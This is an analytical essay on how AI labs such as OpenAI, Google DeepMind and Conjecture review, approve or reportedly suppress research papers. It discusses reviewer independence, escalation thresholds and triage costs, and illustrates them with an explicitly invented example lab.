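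In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about economic research with unwelcome findings, and that at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. WIRED had four sources, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

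In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Landymore paraphrased this as "propaganda arm", which is much harsher than the words eWeek quotes. Cunningham later declined to comment to a reporter, so the public knows his view only through other people's summaries of a leaked message.

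Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the concerns in an internal memo. He wrote that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and should take responsibility for outcomes. He wanted OpenAI to build solutions as well as publish research.

Kwon's view has some merit. A company that discovers its product harms people should probably try to fix it, and a paper alone won't do that. But it would be dangerous to require the company to find a solution before it can publish. Nobody may have a solution to large-scale job losses, and governments would then need to know about them even sooner.

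OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had widened the scope of its economic research since it hired Chatterji, and that the work helped people understand both AI's benefits and the disruption it might cause. This may well be true, but studying more topics is weak evidence that a team can publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI could have answered the complaint much better by pointing to papers it had approved that contained such findings.

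An economist who had worked with OpenAI told WIRED that the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. Under Chatterji, for example, it reported that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. An outsider would need to know which studies went unpublished to tell whether the company was withholding bad results or simply had good ones.

### The studies that OpenAI reportedly stopped

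In the spring of 2026, a *New York Times* article by Jasmine Sun named some of them. According to Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, several unnamed people told Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined five research projects:

- the environmental effects of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT influences people's choice of career
- long-run economic forecasts

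If this is accurate, Lehane had far more power over research than the earlier reports suggested. He responded on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Saunders points out that Lehane did not deny setting some kinds of research aside, and presented it as a preference about method. Lehane may have had a point about the forecasts, since Saunders concedes that it may be too early for long-run predictions about such a new technology. The defence is weaker for the other four, because counting how many women use ChatGPT, for example, is not theoretical work.

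Saunders's conclusion that OpenAI had the answers and chose to hide them goes beyond what the sources reportedly said. Cancelling a project before anyone has collected the data is different from blocking a finished paper, and Saunders admits that nobody knows what the studies would have found.

An author can at least ask for reasons or another opinion if a reviewer blocks her finished paper, but if an executive cancels the project in its first month, there is no paper to review. A lab could review papers fairly, refuse few of them and allow generous appeals, and still prevent awkward results by cancelling projects early. Researchers' freedom therefore depends on who approves projects as well as who approves papers.

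Some of Sun's sources also described a rule that OpenAI would not release research on a problem until it had a solution. A company spokesperson had already given a milder version on the record, telling Lapowsky in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane thought OpenAI should be "both first to truth and come with solutions". Kwon wrote something similar in his memo, so it seems fairly certain that senior people at OpenAI want research to come with solutions. It is still uncertain whether they enforce this as a condition for publishing.

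Fortune (2026) quotes Lehane as saying that OpenAI needs to do a much better job of explaining why AI will be good for people. That is a normal aim for someone in his position, but it makes him a poor judge of a study that might show the opposite.

When OpenAI appointed Chatterji, it promised work on longer-term trends in the labour market. The economic research team has since set out its priorities in *The “How” and “Why”*, which lists layoffs and other labour-market effects among its topics. It explains how the team chooses its questions, but not who approves its findings. OpenAI has also started a programme that supports outside economists in what it calls independent inquiry, and the first group includes researchers from Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley. They have university careers to protect and would probably object loudly if the company suppressed their results, but the programme's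 page has no rule on who decides whether they can publish.

OpenAI, meanwhile, was publishing a large amount of mathematics. In August 2026 it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results that AI had produced on long-standing open problems. On 6 October it released 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. The company warned that results without such a proof might contain errors.

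OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts at once shows that it isn't secretive about everything. But the release doesn't refute the economists' complaint, because a communications department would want to publish a proof that advertises the company's technology. It also shows why counting papers is a bad way to measure openness. If OpenAI had blocked five studies that year and published only these manuscripts, it could have claimed to release more than 99% of its work.

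### What changed, and who decides

In the table, "reported reason" means a reason that employees or other sources gave to journalists.

| Lab | Change | Stated reason | Reported reason | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Several approvals for a paper, and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers | To preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field | To protect Google's competitive position and image | Unknown, beyond "management" |
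| Meta | Stricter review of FAIR's projects before release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | More reluctance to publish unwelcome economic findings | Denies suppressing research, and says it should offer solutions as well as findings | To avoid publicity about AI's harms | Unknown for papers; Lehane reportedly stopped some projects |

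## Google DeepMind's review council and the independence of reviewers

DeepMind has not said who grants the extra approvals that its "strategic" papers reportedly need, but it has described its review council several times. Because it has not published a procedure for papers, outsiders have to judge the council's power mostly from the verbs the company uses to describe it.

### What the council can do

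Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published rules for its work on AI. It does this by "advising and partnering with" research and product teams on the work with the highest impact.

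Advice can't stop a paper unless someone has promised to follow it, and DeepMind makes no such promise. It was more explicit about the council's role in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which answered questions from the British government in October 2023, before a summit on AI safety. The company wrote that the council "makes recommendations" about whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and about the safety conditions a project should meet. The council is therefore an advisory body for models. It would be odd if it had more power over papers, and nothing DeepMind has published suggests that it does.

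Isaac and Larter (2025) later used a stronger verb, writing in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* on DeepMind's website that the council reviews assessments and works to "implement" measures that reduce risk. This is probably loose wording, since the post is about another subject and, according to the 2023 letter, the teams that build the models put those measures in place. But it could mean that the council can order a team to change something.

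A research manager will probably follow a recommendation from the chief operating officer even if the rules don't require it. The lawyers might therefore truthfully tell an author that the council can't block her paper, while her manager truthfully tells her that in practice it can.

The council also might not read her paper. The committee that reviewed AlphaFold in 2022 looked at projects, papers and collaborations. It was probably the same body under an older name, since DeepMind told the British government that the council had been meeting for more than five years. The current list of what the council reviews has "research" in place of "papers", which may mean nothing, since papers are research. But if the council reviews a project when it begins, it may never see the paper that results two years later.

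DeepMind's account of the members changed as well. In June 2023, TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* described a committee of specialists, much like the one that had reviewed AlphaFold. Its members discussed changes to research areas and which projects needed outside advice. Four months later, DeepMind described the council as a rotating group of senior leaders from different teams and functions. Some of those leaders may be ethicists or security specialists. If managers did replace specialists, though, the council gained authority but lost some of the knowledge it needs to question what others tell it.

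The 2018 version of Google's AI Principles, which DeepMind quoted in its letter, lists seven aims, including high standards of scientific excellence, and four kinds of technology that Google would not build, including weapons. Google would go ahead with work that carried a material risk of harm only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. A reviewer could apply that rule to a hazardous appendix, but it doesn't help with training details that a competitor would want or a result that makes a product look weak. The council therefore probably didn't create DeepMind's embargo, which reportedly protected Google's competitive position. Google also revised the principles in 2025, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), so the company can change the standard that the council applies.

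### The staff who prepare the assessments

The council's members are senior leaders with other jobs, so they can't investigate every project. In 2023, a staff team called Responsible Development and Innovation did most of that work. It checked whether a proposed model might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, it worked with the model's developers on a standard Ethics and Safety Assessment, which described the risks, the benefits and any planned safeguards. The team updated the assessment as the model developed, and sometimes consulted outside experts. The council then used the assessment and the results of tests on the model to make its recommendation.

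DeepMind still seems to work in roughly this way. Google's job advertisement *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind* describes a role leading ethics and safety reviews of projects and frequently presenting assessments to the council.

This gives the staff a great deal of influence, because the council mostly considers the risks they bring to it. The developers who help with the assessment also gain some influence. They should be involved because they know the model best, but they usually want approval and can shape the account the council relies on. As a simple precaution, one council member could read the paper itself before each meeting.

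### The other councils

Google has several other bodies with similar names, and only one of them has a stated power to approve anything. In the table, AGI means artificial general intelligence.

| Body | Members | What it considers | Stated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Rotating senior leaders of DeepMind | Research, projects and collaborations | Recommends |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads it; others unknown | Extreme risks from future AGI | None beyond working with the Responsibility and Safety Council |
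| Launch Review forum | Unknown | Launches of DeepMind's models | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and directors of Alphabet, its parent company | Long-term benefits and risks of AGI | Recommends |

The Launch Review forum approves the release of models, and Google doesn't mention papers among its duties.

The AGI Safety Council may be less of a separate check than it looks, because two councils that rely on the same staff team can easily miss the same risk. In 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for an *AGI Safety Manager* to run the council. The manager would be its first operational employee and would join the Responsible Development and Innovation team, write analyses to inform decisions, and help define how the council worked.

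The *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, lists Google's governance forums, including the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council. It omits the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Responsible AI Council, a group with senior executives that Google had set up by 2023 to assess new and high-risk issues. The list is mainly about launches, and the Responsibility and Safety Council also works on projects at an earlier stage, so the omissions may not mean that the older councils had lost importance. DeepMind still described the Responsibility and Safety Council on its website in November 2026.

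### Four tests of independence

A reviewer is independent if she can give an unwelcome verdict without suffering for it, and if nobody can quietly ignore her. Since almost every company would claim this for its reviewers, it is more useful to ask who appoints and pays them, who they report to, whether they can see the work, and whether someone can overrule them without giving a written reason.

DeepMind's council has little independence in appointment and pay because its members are senior employees of the company whose work they review. DeepMind hasn't said who chooses them or how long they serve. Lila Ibrahim, who co-chairs the council, managed day-to-day operations as well as responsibility work when TIME's *Lila Ibrahim* profiled her in 2023, and the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim* lists policy and communications among the functions she leads. If she still has those duties, she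 could review a paper that makes a product look bad while also being responsible for the company's public image.

Ibrahim would not necessarily put the company's image first. She told TIME that DeepMind had technology similar to ChatGPT before ChatGPT came out, and decided not to release it because it tended to get facts wrong. If her account is right, the company's own employees gave up a large commercial lead out of caution. It isn't clear whether the council was involved in that decision.

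Reviewers who are employees can do more than advise. Universities and companies have long had research ethics committees, whose members usually work for the institution. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, notes that these committees can reject a proposal unless the researchers change it. DeepMind could give its council the same power without adding outside members. But ethics committees review proposals before the research begins, so they wouldn't catch a dangerous result that nobody expected.

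The test of reporting lines has become harder to pass since August 2026. When Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai and oversee Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. He is therefore responsible both for a large part of the research and for the product whose reputation it could damage. If he decides what to do with the council's advice, its members have to persuade someone with a direct interest in the answer. He has a strong reason to avoid a disaster, which would hurt the product far more than delaying a paper would, but less reason to publish an awkward benchmark result.

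Some staff worry about DeepMind's independence from Google, rather than its reviewers' independence. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three engineers said that DeepMind was losing some of its separation from Google because it no longer had a chief executive of its own. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend. A lab that is independent of its parent company can still ignore its reviewers, but Google's product plans will probably influence a lab more if Google runs it directly, and the lab's reviewers will feel some of that pressure.

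DeepMind seems to have published no rule on whether executives must give written reasons for their decisions. An executive could apparently reject the council's recommendation without explaining why or telling the author that the council had made one. At OpenAI, employees can at least request a summary of what the safety advisers recommended. Requiring written reasons would be the easiest improvement for DeepMind to make, since a paragraph explaining a decision takes ten minutes to write.

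### The moves of 2024 and 2026

Whether reviewers can see the work depends partly on where they work within the company, and Google has moved its responsibility staff twice in less than three years.

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind. Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, told employees that this would bring the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He was also moving model-building from the research division to DeepMind. Google had recently sent other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety department, where it was putting more money into testing. The staff who joined DeepMind probably found it easier to learn what the developers were doing, but they became less independent because they now belonged to the organisation whose models they examined.

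In September 2026, Google moved about 90 members of DeepMind's AI responsibility team to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story after seeing an internal email and messages between staff, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Team members feared that the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to the work of Gemini's developers. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but the company refused.

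DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) mentions a further concern, that the team might miss cybersecurity threats in new models. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) adds that staff took their objections to managers. Both accounts appear to rest on the *Journal*'s reporting, so the three reports amount to one source. But Google confirmed the move itself when defending it, saying that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products".

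Google's two explanations are hard to reconcile. It reorganised in 2024 to put responsibility staff close to the models, but in 2026 it wanted them close to each other. Both are useful, and a company may reasonably change its mind about which it needs more. But in the reply quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, Google doesn't explain how the 90 people would keep the access to models that the 2024 reorganisation was meant to provide.

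The complaint about independence is less obvious than the one about access, because moving reviewers to global affairs can relieve them of pressure from one department while exposing them to pressure from another. Reviewers should find it easier to criticise Gemini when managers in the organisation that builds it no longer set their pay. But global affairs staff deal with governments that are deciding how strictly to regulate AI, and a finding that a Google model could help someone build a weapon would make their job harder. OpenAI's economists were in a similar position once they worked under the company's chief lobbyist.

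The refused transfers are harder to interpret. Google may have had an ordinary reason, since few reorganisations would survive if everyone who disliked them could opt out. Even so, employees who think their work has been compromised and can't transfer must either put up with it or resign. A company that wants honest reviewers should be wary of refusing transfers, because it could lose the reviewers who care most about honesty.

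There is no public sign that the move changed the council's membership or formal powers. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed Ibrahim and King as co-chairs, and in November it still had the same names and description of the council's work. Companies often forget to update such pages, so this is fairly weak evidence. Pichai and Hassabis didn't mention the council when they announced DeepMind's new leadership in August.

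The council may still have lost influence. If the 90 people include those who write its assessments, it now relies on staff who work for another division and may see less of the models. King's title suggests she may have run the team. If she moved with it, one of the council's two chairs now works in global affairs. Google could clarify both points.

### Distance against access

The two moves show a common difficulty in deciding where to place reviewers. Reviewers who work beside the developers hear about problems early, but they may hesitate to criticise people they see every day, especially if they share a boss. Putting reviewers in a distant department lets them speak more freely, but they may hear about fewer problems.

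A reviewer has to notice a problem and then report it, so the chance that she catches it is the chance that she notices it multiplied by the chance that she reports what she notices. These invented numbers show how the two can pull against each other:

| Where the reviewer works | Notices the problem | Reports it if she notices | Catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the product team | 90% | 60% | 54% |
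| In another department, with little access | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| In another department, with full access | 90% | 95% | 86% |

In this example, the reviewer who moves away from the product team becomes much more honest and slightly less useful. With different numbers she would become more useful, so nobody can tell from the organisation chart alone whether Google's 2026 move made its models safer or less safe. It would help to know how many serious problems the team found before and after the move, and how long developers took to answer its questions.

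The last row shows that a company can get most of the benefit of both by putting reviewers in a separate department and giving them a written right to read drafts, examine data, run the model and talk to the researchers alone. More people then learn the company's secrets, and developers lose time to questions. The 90% in that row is also rather optimistic, because a written right can't replace everything people learn from conversations over lunch. But these drawbacks seem small compared with missing nearly half the problems.

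### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often deal with the same difficulty by dividing risk management into "three lines of defence". The people who do the work are the first line, and they are responsible for the risks it creates. Risk and compliance specialists are the second. They set rules, give advice, and challenge decisions they think are wrong. Internal auditors are the third. They check whether everyone else follows the rules, and they report to the board so that managers can't suppress their findings.

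In publication review, authors and research managers do the work, and hazard reviewers challenge it. Auditors would examine past decisions, not decide whether to publish a particular paper. They would check whether the right people saw each paper, whether anyone overruled them, and whether the record includes a reason.

DeepMind has something like the first two lines. Its developers help identify the risks of their own models, and the responsibility staff and the council examine them. But the division is blurred because the council consists of senior leaders from across the company, some of whom presumably run the teams whose work it reviews. DeepMind doesn't seem to have described any audit of its decisions on papers. Under this model, it makes sense to take risk specialists out of the department that builds the product, as Google did in 2026, but less sense to put them in a department whose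 staff have their own reasons to dislike bad news.

Having three lines of defense can also make people careless. An author may skip a difficult check because a reviewer will do it, while the reviewer assumes the author already has. Auditors arrive too late to stop a hazardous paper, so they are most useful for finding bad habits before these lead to the publication of something dangerous.

The invented lab requires both the head of research and the biosecurity reviewer to approve the protein paper's appendix, but this rule adds little protection if the reviewer works for the head of research. If she copies her boss's decision, the chance that a hazardous appendix is published rises from 9% back to 30%.

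The reviewer reports to the lab's head of security, who runs no product and doesn't deal with the press. She serves a fixed three-year term. Nobody can overrule her on the appendix, but an executive could try to replace her with someone more agreeable, so the board has to approve her appointment and any dismissal. She can read the whole paper, including the commercial training details, because she can't judge the appendix without knowing what a reader could combine it with.

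Once a year, the lab's auditors choose 60 of its 1,000 papers at random and check whether each had the review that the rules require. If 50 papers lacked that review, the auditors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, compared with about 79% if they sampled 30. The auditors report the result to the board and send the authors a copy.

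## Sorting papers and deciding which ones go higher

The invented lab's biosecurity reviewer can stop a hazardous appendix, but she can't read 1,000 papers a year to find one. Somebody has to pick out the few papers that need her review, with so little extra work that researchers whose papers don't need it hardly notice. This first sorting is called triage.

### Four levels

One workable arrangement has four levels. Every author fills in a short form, and if the answers raise a concern, a trained reviewer reads the paper. The reviewer sends the few papers that are still worrying to a panel, and an executive settles disputes. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes a similar system for conferences, in which ordinary reviewers flag papers and a smaller, more varied committee of experts examines them. Only the committee needs thorough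 training, but ordinary reviewers will fail to flag some papers that need a closer look, a drawback acknowledged in the proposal.

Each level needs an escalation threshold, which is the stated condition for moving a paper up, as well as a named decider and a deadline. The invented lab uses these, with deadlines in working days:

| Level | What brings a paper here | Who decides | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
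|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Every paper | The author answers and her manager signs | 2 days | An unflagged paper goes ahead |
| Trained reviewer | A worrying answer on the form, or a colleague's request | The reviewer, who can clear a paper or send it up but can't refuse it | 5 days | The paper goes to the panel |
| Panel of three | The reviewer can't rule out serious harm, or is late | The panel, if all three agree | 10 days | The paper goes to the head of research |
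| Head of research | The panel disagrees, or is late | The head of research, together with the biosecurity reviewer for a hazardous appendix | 5 days | The main text can appear, but the disputed part stays out until they decide |

The last column needs the most thought. An overworked reviewer who doesn't respond can release a hazardous paper if silence counts as approval, or block a paper without giving a reason if it counts as refusal. Sending late papers to the next level up avoids both problems and gives her a reason to be punctual, since her superiors will see every paper she neglects. At the top level, where there is nobody left to send the paper to, the lab holds back only the disputed part.

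Very few papers go through all four levels, and those that do wait at most 22 working days, about as long as Twitter's review took.

### What the sorting costs

Suppose that 20 of the lab's 1,000 papers need expert review, and that the form flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It then flags 18 papers correctly and 98 wrongly, and misses two. Only 18 of its 116 flags, about 16%, are right, because papers that don't need review outnumber those that do by 49 to one. These numbers are invented, but when few papers need review, even a fairly accurate form will generally flag more papers wrongly than correctly.

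The proportion of correct flags falls sharply when dangerous papers are rarer. If only two papers in 1,000 need review, the form flags about 102, and fewer than 2% of them are flagged correctly. The trained reviewer would read about 56 papers for each one that needed her review. After months of harmless papers, she might well stop reading carefully.

To estimate the hours involved, suppose the form takes 15 minutes, the trained reviewer spends three hours on a paper, each panel member spends four, and the head of research spends two. Assume the same error rates as earlier, with the trained reviewer clearing 30% of the papers that should go further and sending up 10% of those that shouldn't. If 20 papers need expert review, the panel sees about 22 papers, and four of them end in a dispute.

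| Level | Papers | Hours per paper | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Trained reviewer | 116 | 3 | 348 |
| Panel of three | 22 | 12 | 264 |
| Head of research | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | | | 870 |

This takes little staff time for a lab of that size. The trained reviewer would need 3,000 hours to read everything, nearly two full-time jobs, and a panel would need 12,000.

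The results for safety are less reassuring. The form misses two of the 20 papers and the reviewer wrongly clears about five more, so the panel sees only about 13. An extra level would make this worse, because one more person would have to recognise the problem before the paper reached the panel. If a second trained reader worked alongside the first and either could send a paper up, the panel would see about 16 of the 20, but this would take roughly 500 more hours a year.

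A lab could also change the form so that it flags fewer papers. If a new version flagged only 5% of harmless papers and 80% of the others, it would save the trained reviewer 153 hours a year but miss two more papers than the old form. The old form seems better unless trained reviewers are very scarce.

Three hours may be too low an estimate for a disputed paper. The only public measure of effort seems to come from the Google paper that took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. At ten minutes an email, that is about 17 hours, not counting time spent reading the paper.

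The lab's records won't show how many papers the form missed. Auditors who reread 60 of the 884 papers it didn't flag would have only about a 13% chance of finding either of the two it missed. A more useful check would be to fill in the form for a few old papers that experts have already judged and see which ones it flags.

### Three kinds of trigger

A list of topics is the easiest trigger to apply, because an author knows without training whether her paper is about viruses or face recognition. But a paper's topic is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A list that includes viruses will flag a harmless program for scheduling vaccinations, and no list can include dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

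Listing topics that authors may publish without review is riskier still. In a statement quoted in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, Anthropic said it considered no research area "blanket safe to publish", weighed each release separately, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases.

It is better to ask what a paper adds for someone who wants to misuse it. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, recommends that authors focus on the "marginal capability increase" from their work. Every paper on face recognition shares the risk of abusive surveillance, so an author who only repeats that risk tells a reviewer nothing new. She should explain what her paper lets a reader do that he couldn't do before. Partnership on AI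 also recommends that authors report how much computing power they used, partly because this indicates what a malicious group would need to build something similar.

This trigger has two weaknesses. A small improvement can lead many people to start using a harmful technology, as Partnership on AI concedes. Also, the person who can best estimate what a paper adds is its author, who wants to publish it. The white paper warns against judging a paper only by the risks its author admits, because authors would then have a reason to hide risks.

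Partnership on AI also suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with their laboratories. Its list of factors for a higher level mixes topics with estimates:

- the work makes some activity possible on a vastly larger scale
- it involves vulnerable communities or protected characteristics, such as race
- it is a significant advance in a contentious field
- it departs radically from the usual designs for machine-learning systems
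- it allows a system to impersonate people or imitate human abilities
- its applications could infringe rights or weaken institutions

By 2026 the fifth factor would cover most papers on chatbots, so a lab that copied the list unchanged would flag far too much.

The last kind of trigger is disagreement among reviewers. A lab can use it without first defining what makes a paper dangerous, since a paper that divides two competent readers is probably a hard case. Google's cloud division used a similar rule for custom AI projects with customers. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), a committee of four senior executives had to agree fully on every decision, and escalated cases as needed.

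However, a lab can't use disagreement between reviewers for the first sorting, because at least two people must already have read the paper. Disagreement also won't reveal a problem that every reviewer misses. The threshold for sending a paper higher should be low, because one objection may be the only warning a lab gets. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, read the full review histories of 25 papers with ethics flags at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. A rule that required a majority would have ignored most of those flags, although some of them may have been unwarranted.

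The invented lab uses the topic list on the form because authors need something simple there. The trained reviewer estimates what the paper adds. If there is disagreement, the paper goes from the panel to the head of research.

### Google's list of sensitive topics

Google's "sensitive topics" review has the best-documented topic list at an AI company. Three employees told Reuters that the review began in June 2020. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects. According to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

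The list covered dozens of subjects. Some concerned systems that analyse faces or sentiment, or that categorise people by race, gender or political affiliation. Others were countries (China, Iran and Israel) or industries, including oil, insurance, telecoms, home security and self-driving vehicles. The list also included COVID-19, religion, location data, systems that recommend or personalise content, and any study of bias in Google's services.

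Most of these subjects have little to do with whether a reader could misuse the paper. Writing about the oil industry isn't dangerous, for example, but oil companies can be customers. Review by lawyers, policy staff and publicists suits these subjects but would be a poor way to find hazards. Google did at least ask researchers to seek review before starting work, when plans are easier to change.

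Reuters found three papers that reviewers had asked authors to soften. It isn't clear that the topic list led to any of these requests, since managers sometimes intervened later in the process.

The manager who told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in a paper about recommendation systems, such as YouTube's, added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. A draft raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. The published version instead states that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google products.

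The second paper, the foreign-language study, toned down a remark about Google Translate's mistakes. It kept a sentence about reviewing and fixing inaccurate translations, so a careful reader could still guess that some translations had been wrong.

The third, the paper with more than 100 emails, showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors took out a passage on how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, later emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He listed changes such as "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", according to *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, a Reuters story from February 2021 carried by BusinessLive. Google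 denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone and said the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately.

Google's reply accounts for the lawyers' removal of "breach" better than their removal of "concerns", which has no legal meaning. "Breach" has one, and a lawyer may reasonably object to a scientist who uses it loosely.

### The questionnaire that Google promised

At a staff meeting in February 2021, Jeff Dean said the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, announced a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and help scientists through the reviews. Teams were already trying it out, and everyone would have it by the end of June, BusinessLive reports.

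This was sensible, because with a questionnaire everyone can answer the same questions instead of guessing what counts as sensitive. At the end of the year, Google announced that it had updated its research review to make it more consistent and transparent, but it gave no details and didn't mention a questionnaire.

Researchers' accounts were less favorable. In October 2021, The Next Web's *Google channels Big Tobacco with dystopian research censorship* (2021) cited Business Insider interviews in which Google researchers complained about lawyers' involvement in their work. Alex Hanna, a research scientist who left Google in February 2022, told Tech Brew (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022) that the approval process was arduous and "arbitrary" and that a paper's reception depended heavily on which reviewer it got. Google declined to tell the same reporter whether it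 had changed the process, although it had announced a change six months earlier.

Hanna had gone to work for Timnit Gebru's new institute, so she was not a neutral witness. But she had stayed for about seven months after the questionnaire was due, and her complaint is specific enough to be useful. A questionnaire makes the first sorting more uniform, but reviewers may still judge the same paper differently. A company could test for this by giving two reviewers the same ten papers, without telling either what the other thought.

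### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is almost the opposite of Google's list. Conjecture, a small AI safety company, wanted to avoid spreading ideas that would make AI systems more capable. Its policy covered only that hazard, and explicitly left out public relations and reputation. Every project had one of three levels:

- Secret information went only to people on a written list.
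- Private information went to defined groups, such as the company's staff.
- Public information could go to anyone.

The project's leader and the "infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy, chose the level at the start. Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to be secret by default.

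Making a project less secret was much harder. It could go from secret to private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. Going from private to public required the consent of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The coordinator had no stated vote at that last step unless he belonged to the project. His "final word" and "final veto" applied instead to letting another person in on a secret.

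Because every member has a veto, the unanimity rule makes publication less likely as a team grows. At the 10% error rate used earlier, ten members judging independently would approve only 35% of harmless releases. Researchers usually want to publish their own work, so they would probably object less often than that. Still, a project's size has no obvious connection to its danger. One member could also hold up a paper indefinitely, because the policy gave no deadline and no way around an objection.

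Conjecture had good reason to be cautious, because it assumed that anything made public would stay public. Its rules also make clear who must agree to what. They could suit a few dangerous projects at a larger lab, but would be unworkable for 1,000 papers.

### Review at the start of a project

Conjecture sorted projects before there was anything to publish, and Partnership on AI had recommended something similar in 2021. Partnership on AI argued that a team can still change its plans when it first forms an idea. By the time a paper exists, the data and experiments exist too, so the team can only cut material from the paper, delay it or withhold it. If teams dealt with risks early, journals and conferences would rarely need to refuse a paper for safety reasons.

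The white paper doesn't ask for formal approval in every case. A research leader could discuss possible harms with her team from time to time and save thorough review for work with high stakes or a large expected advance. She should also praise researchers who point out problems, since many fear losing funding or missing a publication if they do.

Some evidence suggests that late review has little effect. Nishi and colleagues followed 446 ICLR papers that received an ethics flag, did not appear at the conference, and later came out elsewhere. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing relevant to the concern, and in 153 they changed mainly the wording. Only 76, or 17%, changed their methods or procedures. Some authors offered concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

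An employer would probably do better than that. ICLR has no influence over authors once it rejects their paper, whereas a company can still refuse permission to publish. The study also leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, so it may underestimate the flags' effect. But even a company can't change how its researchers have already collected their data.

Research ethics committees already work at this stage. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) notes that Microsoft Research created a similar body in 2013 and Google DeepMind did so in 2019.

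Early review has two dangers. Reviewers can't foresee every result, but an author may treat their approval in January as permission to publish whatever she finds by December. An executive can also use early review to stop an awkward study before it produces any findings, as Chris Lehane reportedly did at OpenAI. The invented lab therefore uses its form twice, at the start of a project and again before submission, which takes authors another 250 hours a year. Early reviewers can suggest changes or restrict access to dangerous material, but only the head of research can cancel a project, and she must give the team written reasons.

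For the protein-design paper, this would have meant that the author and the biosecurity reviewer met a year earlier. They might have agreed then to keep the sensitive material separate, so that the rest of the paper didn't depend on it.

### How thresholds fail

A flag raised after approval does the most damage to trust. Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) reports that Gebru had already sent her approved paper to a conference when an executive told her that product leaders and others objected. Authors can't plan around an approval that might be withdrawn at any moment, but a lab can't ignore a real danger because someone noticed it late. The invented lab lets people reopen a cleared paper only for a serious hazard or a legal breach, and whoever asks must sign the request.

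Queues are a less visible problem. The trained reviewer's 348 hours a year average under seven a week, but conference deadlines bunch the work together. If 46 of the 116 flagged papers arrive in the same fortnight, they need 138 hours of reading, and one full-time reviewer has 80. She will either miss her own deadline on about 20 papers or skim all 46. The lab could lend her a second reader for those weeks, or ask for forms a month before each big conference.

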